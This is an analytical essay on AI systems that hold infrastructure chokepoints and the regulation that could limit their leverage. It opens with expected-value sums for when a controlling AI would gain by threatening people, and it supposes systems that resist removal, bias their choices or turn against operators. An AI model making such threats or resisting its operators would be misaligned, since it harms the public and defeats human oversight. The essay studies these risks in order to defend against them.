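Suppose a successful threat is worth 100 to the system that runs the bridge, a failed one is worth 0, and going on as before is worth 60. If the system has no objection to threats, it gains on average from making one only when the chance of success is above 60 percent. If it objects to threats enough to lower the value of either outcome by 20, the chance must be above 80 percent. If it has no objection and failure would only mean a transfer to duller work, worth 40, the chance need only be above about 33 percent. If failure is again worth 0 but success is worth only 65, because the system already has nearly everything it wants, the chance must be above about 92 percent.

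Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments avoid these calculations by imagining a system so capable that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system is almost certain to succeed, so the risk of failure hardly matters. It can also get around any prohibition, because its designers will always have forgotten to forbid some route. Even a system that wanted to make a single paperclip might take over the world to check that it had made one. But taking over would be much less attractive if it carried a 1 percent risk that somebody would destroy the paperclip.

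A less capable system that has to rely on chokepoints has only a few routes to power, and people know where they are. Designers could try to train an AI that operates a bridge never to hold up traffic for its own gain, which is a far narrower task than ruling out every possible way of taking over. The training might not hold, but a prohibition is more useful when there are few ways around it.

Power gained this way may also be worth less than it looks. Carlsmith compares taking over a flourishing kingdom with taking over one that the conqueror first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. A system that got its demands met by blacking out a country for a week would control a poorer country, with damaged data centres and people who hated the system.

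Studies of infrastructure can help estimate several of these quantities. Records of past seizures and repairs provide evidence about $q$. Contracts, backups and the law provide evidence about what happens to an AI system that fails. Economists can estimate the most that users would concede, which limits what a successful system could obtain.

None of this shows how much a system would value those concessions, its present work or not threatening people. Suppose the town could hire either of two AI systems to run the bridge. One wants deliveries to arrive on time, and the other wants never to be replaced. Both would have the same controls, the same chance of holding out against the constables and the same $70,000 a week to bargain over. The first would lose by raising the bridge, while the second might gain. To tell them apart, the council would have to study how each system had been trained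 and how it behaved.

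## What protective regulation can and cannot do

Even if the council can't tell which kind of AI system it has hired, it can limit what either kind would gain by raising the bridge. Governments already have several kinds of rules that might help, although they wrote most of them for companies.

| Kind of rule | What it acts on | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and neutrality | The terms on which customers get a service | EU Digital Markets Act | Has bound the largest platforms since March 2024 |
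| Ownership | Who may hold the shares | Dutch separation of energy networks from energy suppliers | In force |
| Supplier oversight | How well a supplier prepares for failures | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK critical third parties regime | In force, with few AI specialists in view |
| AI duties | How people design and supervise an AI system | EU AI Act | Most infrastructure duties start in December 2027 |
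| Fallback | What people can do without the service | North American rules on backup control centres for the grid | In force |

### Equal treatment

Access rules make the owner of a bottleneck serve its competitors on fair terms. American judges have been reluctant to order this under antitrust law since *Trinko*, while European judges have been more willing to since the Android Auto ruling. The Digital Markets Act goes further by restricting in advance how designated "gatekeepers" may favour their own services. When the EU adopted the Act in 2022, its list of services included cloud computing and virtual assistants but had no separate entry for AI models.

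Besanson and Celani propose a similar duty for AI in *The Inference Bottleneck*. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.) The duty would apply only to a provider that met three conditions:

1. Its customers could not switch without rebuilding and retesting their products, or accepting worse or costlier ones.
2. It sells products that compete with its customers' products.
3. It can put those customers at a disadvantage without raising its prices, for example by answering them more slowly or withholding features.

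They don't require the service to be indispensable, so their test is easier to meet than the one for an essential facility.

To detect discrimination, an auditor would compare the service the provider gives its own applications with the service it gives similar outside developers, for the same region, load and type of contract. The comparison would cover how long the slowest replies take and how often requests fail or the provider refuses them. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps of more than about 15 percent over a rolling seven days, unless the provider has documented a good reason. An application may be faster simply because it runs in the same data centre as the model. The auditor would also check whether a model that picks tools or services for its users picks its maker's own more often than their quality justifies. Providers would have to record which tools the model could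 have used, which it chose and whether a commercial deal affected the choice.

Those records could help detect an AI system acting on its own aims, provided the system cannot edit them. Without them, a small bias across millions of choices is very hard to see.

If auditors compare averages, the 15 percent test can miss the complete exclusion of one customer. Suppose a provider refuses 1 percent of requests from its own applications and 1 percent from each of 1,000 outside customers of equal size. If an AI system then refused every request from one of those customers, the average refusal rate for outsiders would rise only to 1.1 percent. That is about 10 percent above the rate for the provider's own applications, so the provider would pass. Auditors could avoid this by checking each customer separately. They would still miss an AI system that replied promptly to a haulier but wrote it bad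 software, because the test measures only speed and refusals.

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, law professor Barnett (2026) argues that regulators should not intervene in AI markets this early. He points out that no company is the only source of AI chips, cloud computing, models or applications. Investors had put nearly $99 billion into independent model developers by August 2025, and these developers usually have non-exclusive contracts with several large technology companies. Market leaders in technology also tend to fall suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple and Android overtook them, and Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, shortly before its shares collapsed.

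This is a persuasive account of competition between AI companies, and it fits the finding that no AI service is yet a chokepoint for society as a whole. The Cisco example is less relevant to leverage, since customers kept using the company's routers after investors lost interest in its shares. Barnett also wants regulators to wait for evidence of harm. That makes sense for high prices, but the holder of a chokepoint may leave no visible harm if its threats work. But a regulator could use the same argument to justify intervening against any large company. Besanson and Celani require evidence that customers would find it difficult or expensive to switch before any duty applies. Such evidence would give regulators a firmer basis for decisions than suspicion or the absence of complaints.

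Even a neutrality rule that worked perfectly would prevent only unequal treatment. An AI system could threaten to stop serving everyone without breaking the rule. The rule might also make developers more dependent on a single supplier, because a developer who can count on fair treatment has less reason to pay for a second one.

### Separate owners

Ownership rules are meant to remove the motive for discrimination. Otter Tail wanted to keep towns from using its power lines because it also sold electricity to their residents. A company that only ran the lines would have had no electricity sales to protect.

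The Netherlands requires this separation for local electricity and gas networks. Private investors may not own the network companies, and a network company may not belong to the same group as a business that produces or sells energy. The energy companies Essent, Eneco and Delta challenged the rules. In 2013 the European Court of Justice held that EU countries may choose public ownership but must still respect the free movement of capital. It accepted that fair access to the networks, investment in them and an end to hidden subsidies between the two businesses could justify the restrictions. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the rules in 2015, and the new Energy Act that took effect in January 2026 kept them.

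However, the Dutch rules only separate ownership. The public network company and a private energy supplier could still use the same AI model, even with no owner in common. If the model had aims of its own, it could use its position in the network to help or harm suppliers. A rule to prevent this would have to stop one model from running both a network and the businesses that depend on it.

Investment screening has the same gap. Under a British law in force since January 2022, a buyer needs the government's approval to acquire more than 25 percent of a company in sensitive areas of sectors such as energy, communications and AI. Ministers can also review some deals that give the buyer a right to direct the use of equipment or software, but nobody has to report those deals in advance. If a grid company subscribes to an AI controller, both the company and the officials who screen investments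 will probably consider the subscription an ordinary purchase.

### Inspecting the suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising companies because others depend on their services. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and insurers must keep registers of their technology contracts. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by the EU markets regulator ESMA, describes how supervisors used these registers to find suppliers that support critical functions and would be hard to replace. The suppliers could respond before supervisors made a final decision on whether to designate them as critical.

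The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* mentions the three large cloud providers, Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. No specialist AI developer was on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers could come under direct supervision.

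Britain began later, when the Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They covered the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The law does not limit the length of the list, but Wraight reports that the government expects it to stay short. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee has said ministers may need to add specific AI firms.

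British financial regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would cope with disruption and make rules for it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that this oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

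This kind of oversight could reveal shared dependencies that no single bank can see. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research finding that institutions using the same AI technology may share risks even when they use it for different tasks. A regulator that made every large supplier name the models inside its products could discover that a bank's fraud detection and its backup system relied on the same model. But regulators look mainly for accidents and outside attacks. A supplier could pass every test of how quickly it restores a failed data centre without anyone checking whether it could remove an AI system that resisted.

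The regulators also have limited reach. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers, even with some of the providers' European subsidiaries on the list. A subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg can answer regulators' letters and pay fines, but the engineers who could shut out a hostile AI system may work in Seattle. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate, which should help them share information but gives them no additional authority in the United States.

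Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the British government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith objects to how much discretion this would give ministers. A foreign company might also refuse inspection, and the government's strongest response would be to threaten its access to British customers.

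DORA's enforcement powers raise the same difficulty. European overseers can recommend changes and fine a supplier that withholds information. If a supplier ignores a serious recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using its service. British regulators can give a supplier binding instructions or bar it from serving financial firms. These powers would work well against a company that feared losing customers. But if an AI system had taken control of a cloud that most banks relied on and was threatening to cut them off, an order to stop using that cloud would cause the same harm.

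### Duties for the AI system

The EU's AI Act is aimed more directly at the bridge controller. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of such systems must assess their risks, build them to keep logs, and make sure people can understand, override and stop them. Companies that use them must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority.

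These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that AI safety components in machinery have mostly moved from the Act's high-risk rules to the EU's separate rules for machines.

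The delay matters partly because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A controller that a water company installs in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would apply to the same product if it launched a month later. Systems that are updated often are less likely to stay exempt, because one of the updates might count as a significant change.

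The category of "safety component" may also be narrow. The explanatory text of the 2024 Act describes components that protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function, such as a water-pressure monitor or a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre. On a strict reading, an AI system that warned of danger on the grid would be covered, but one that ran the grid might not be. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, and for chokepoints the most important question may be whether an AI system that runs infrastructure counts as a safety component.

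Payments are largely outside these infrastructure duties, even though card networks are among the chokepoints best suited to selective threats. The Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud.

Since August 2025, another part of the Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, though makers of older models have until August 2027. A voluntary code, which many companies use to show that they comply, counts loss of human control among those risks. The requirement covers a model wherever people install it, but its maker can't easily foresee that forty water companies will each give it a little more authority each year.

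Even after the infrastructure duties take effect, a right to stop an AI system won't ensure that anyone can take over its work. A grid company could give a well-trained supervisor a stop button and still have nobody who could balance the grid after the supervisor pressed it.

### A second source where it counts

The rules discussed so far are meant to limit what the holder of a chokepoint does with it. Diversification works even if those rules fail, because it raises W, which is what people would still have without the holder's service.

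Governments reduce leverage far more by diversifying supply at a chokepoint than in an ordinary sector. The formula from Clayton and colleagues, with the values used earlier for finance, gives a holder of 95 percent of foreign supply a power of 0.42. If a second source takes over ten percentage points of that supply, the holder's power falls to 0.26. In an ordinary goods sector of the same size, where a holder has half the foreign supply and buyers can switch easily, the same shift lowers power from 0.013 to 0.010. The reduction is about fifty times as large in finance.

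Ten more percentage points triple what the target would have left at the chokepoint, but add only a fifth in the ordinary sector. Finance is also harder to replace. Clayton and colleagues therefore conclude that countries could get much of the security they want with little overall fragmentation.

The cost is much higher if every country builds its own version of everything. Suppose ten towns share a payment network that is worth $90 a week to each of them, and each town also has a local service worth $60 a week. Whoever controls the network can demand $30 a week from each town, leaving it with $60. If a town leaves the network, more of its shops use the local service, which raises the service's value to $65. The town gains $5 a week by leaving, but if all ten leave, each ends up with $65 instead of the $90 it could have had from the shared network without coercion.

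The figures are invented, but the reasoning comes from Clayton and colleagues. If the law reliably limited the holder to $10 a week, each town would keep $80 and stay. Neutrality rules might therefore let people share an efficient network without fear, which is an argument for them that is separate from competition between companies. The argument holds only if the limit binds whoever actually controls the network. A law that restrained the owner but not the owner's AI system would give the towns a false sense of security.

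A small second source also has to be ready when people need it. If it can carry a tenth of normal traffic, officials should decide beforehand who gets that tenth, or it may go to whoever pays most or arrives first. The second source must also run on a different AI model from the main supplier's, or both could stop at once.

Making it easier to switch providers is cheaper than building new infrastructure. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider, and from January 2027 it will ban switching charges. This should help a company that wants to leave one cloud, or that an AI system has singled out, but it won't create the spare computers needed if a large cloud stopped serving all its customers at once.

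### Practising without the machine

Some rules already require operators to practise for the loss of their usual systems. Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid must have a backup for their main control centre. Every year they have to show how long the changeover takes and run the backup for at least two hours. This is a good model for AI because it tests performance, while many resilience rules mainly require a plan. But a backup centre may use the same software as the main one, and a struggle for control might last days rather than two hours.

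After staff restored Ukraine's electricity by hand in 2015, US Senator Angus King and others proposed studying whether older, non-digital controls and manual procedures could protect the American grid. In 2019 Congress approved a two-year pilot programme, which funded research but did not require any company to install such controls.

The aviation industry has had longer than grid operators to learn how automation erodes skill. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. Pilots can practise on ordinary flights or in a simulator. Grid operators also have simulators, but trainees cannot safely practise on a whole national grid, so an emergency might be the first full test of their skills.

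Suppose a keeper who practises every month costs the town $1,000 a week and could hold trade at $80,000 a week if every AI controller stopped, while a novice could manage only $50,000. If training a new keeper takes ten weeks, having one ready saves $300,000 each time the controllers stop. Counting outages alone, the salary pays for itself if they stop more often than about once in six years. The keeper also lowers the most that the controllers could together demand, from $50,000 a week to $20,000, even if they never stop.

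Practice days without AI, starting with tasks where mistakes are harmless, would also show regulators how large W is for each hospital, bank or water company. Companies would resist, because a day of slow work costs money and the results might embarrass them. Regulators could begin with the facilities where a failure would be worst. They could also keep the results confidential, since a published list of the least prepared companies would help anyone choosing a target.

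### Limits on one model

A more direct approach would limit how many facilities one AI model may operate. No government appears to have adopted such a rule for infrastructure, but regulators have applied the idea to other technology. In January 2020 the British government said suppliers it considered high-risk, chiefly Huawei, could provide no more than 35 percent of certain parts of a mobile or broadband network and nothing at its core. American nuclear regulators expect designers to show that a plant could cope if one software fault disabled its whole digital protection system at once. Designers often meet this expectation by adding equipment that works differently.

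Suppose forty water and power companies all use one model, and it has a 1 percent chance each year of turning against its operators. If a limit on how many companies can use the same model leads them to divide equally among four models with the same risk, the chance that at least one turns rises to about 4 percent. The average number of companies affected each year stays the same. But an incident would usually involve ten companies instead of forty, and the other thirty could lend engineers and supplies. The limit makes incidents more frequent but much easier to survive. This assumes that the models fail independently. Four models trained on similar data by similar methods might all have the same flaw, in which case the limit would achieve little.

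A national limit also doesn't protect individual customers. If four models each ran a quarter of the country's hospitals, every hospital could still depend completely on one of them. Protecting a hospital takes a second system that its own staff can use, and for many hospitals that would cost too much. Giving several models access to the same controls could even increase the risk, since any one of them might be able to interfere.

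Regulators would have to define which versions count as the same model before they could total the facilities it runs. Companies often adjust a model for one customer or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and research would have to establish whether the result still shares the original's aims. Regulators would also need to know where each model was in use, and New York City had no complete inventory even of its own agencies' AI tools.

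Setting a limit before companies install equipment is much cheaper than setting one afterwards. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, estimated that complying with the 35 percent limit on Huawei equipment would cost it £500 million. Six months later the government decided that companies had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.
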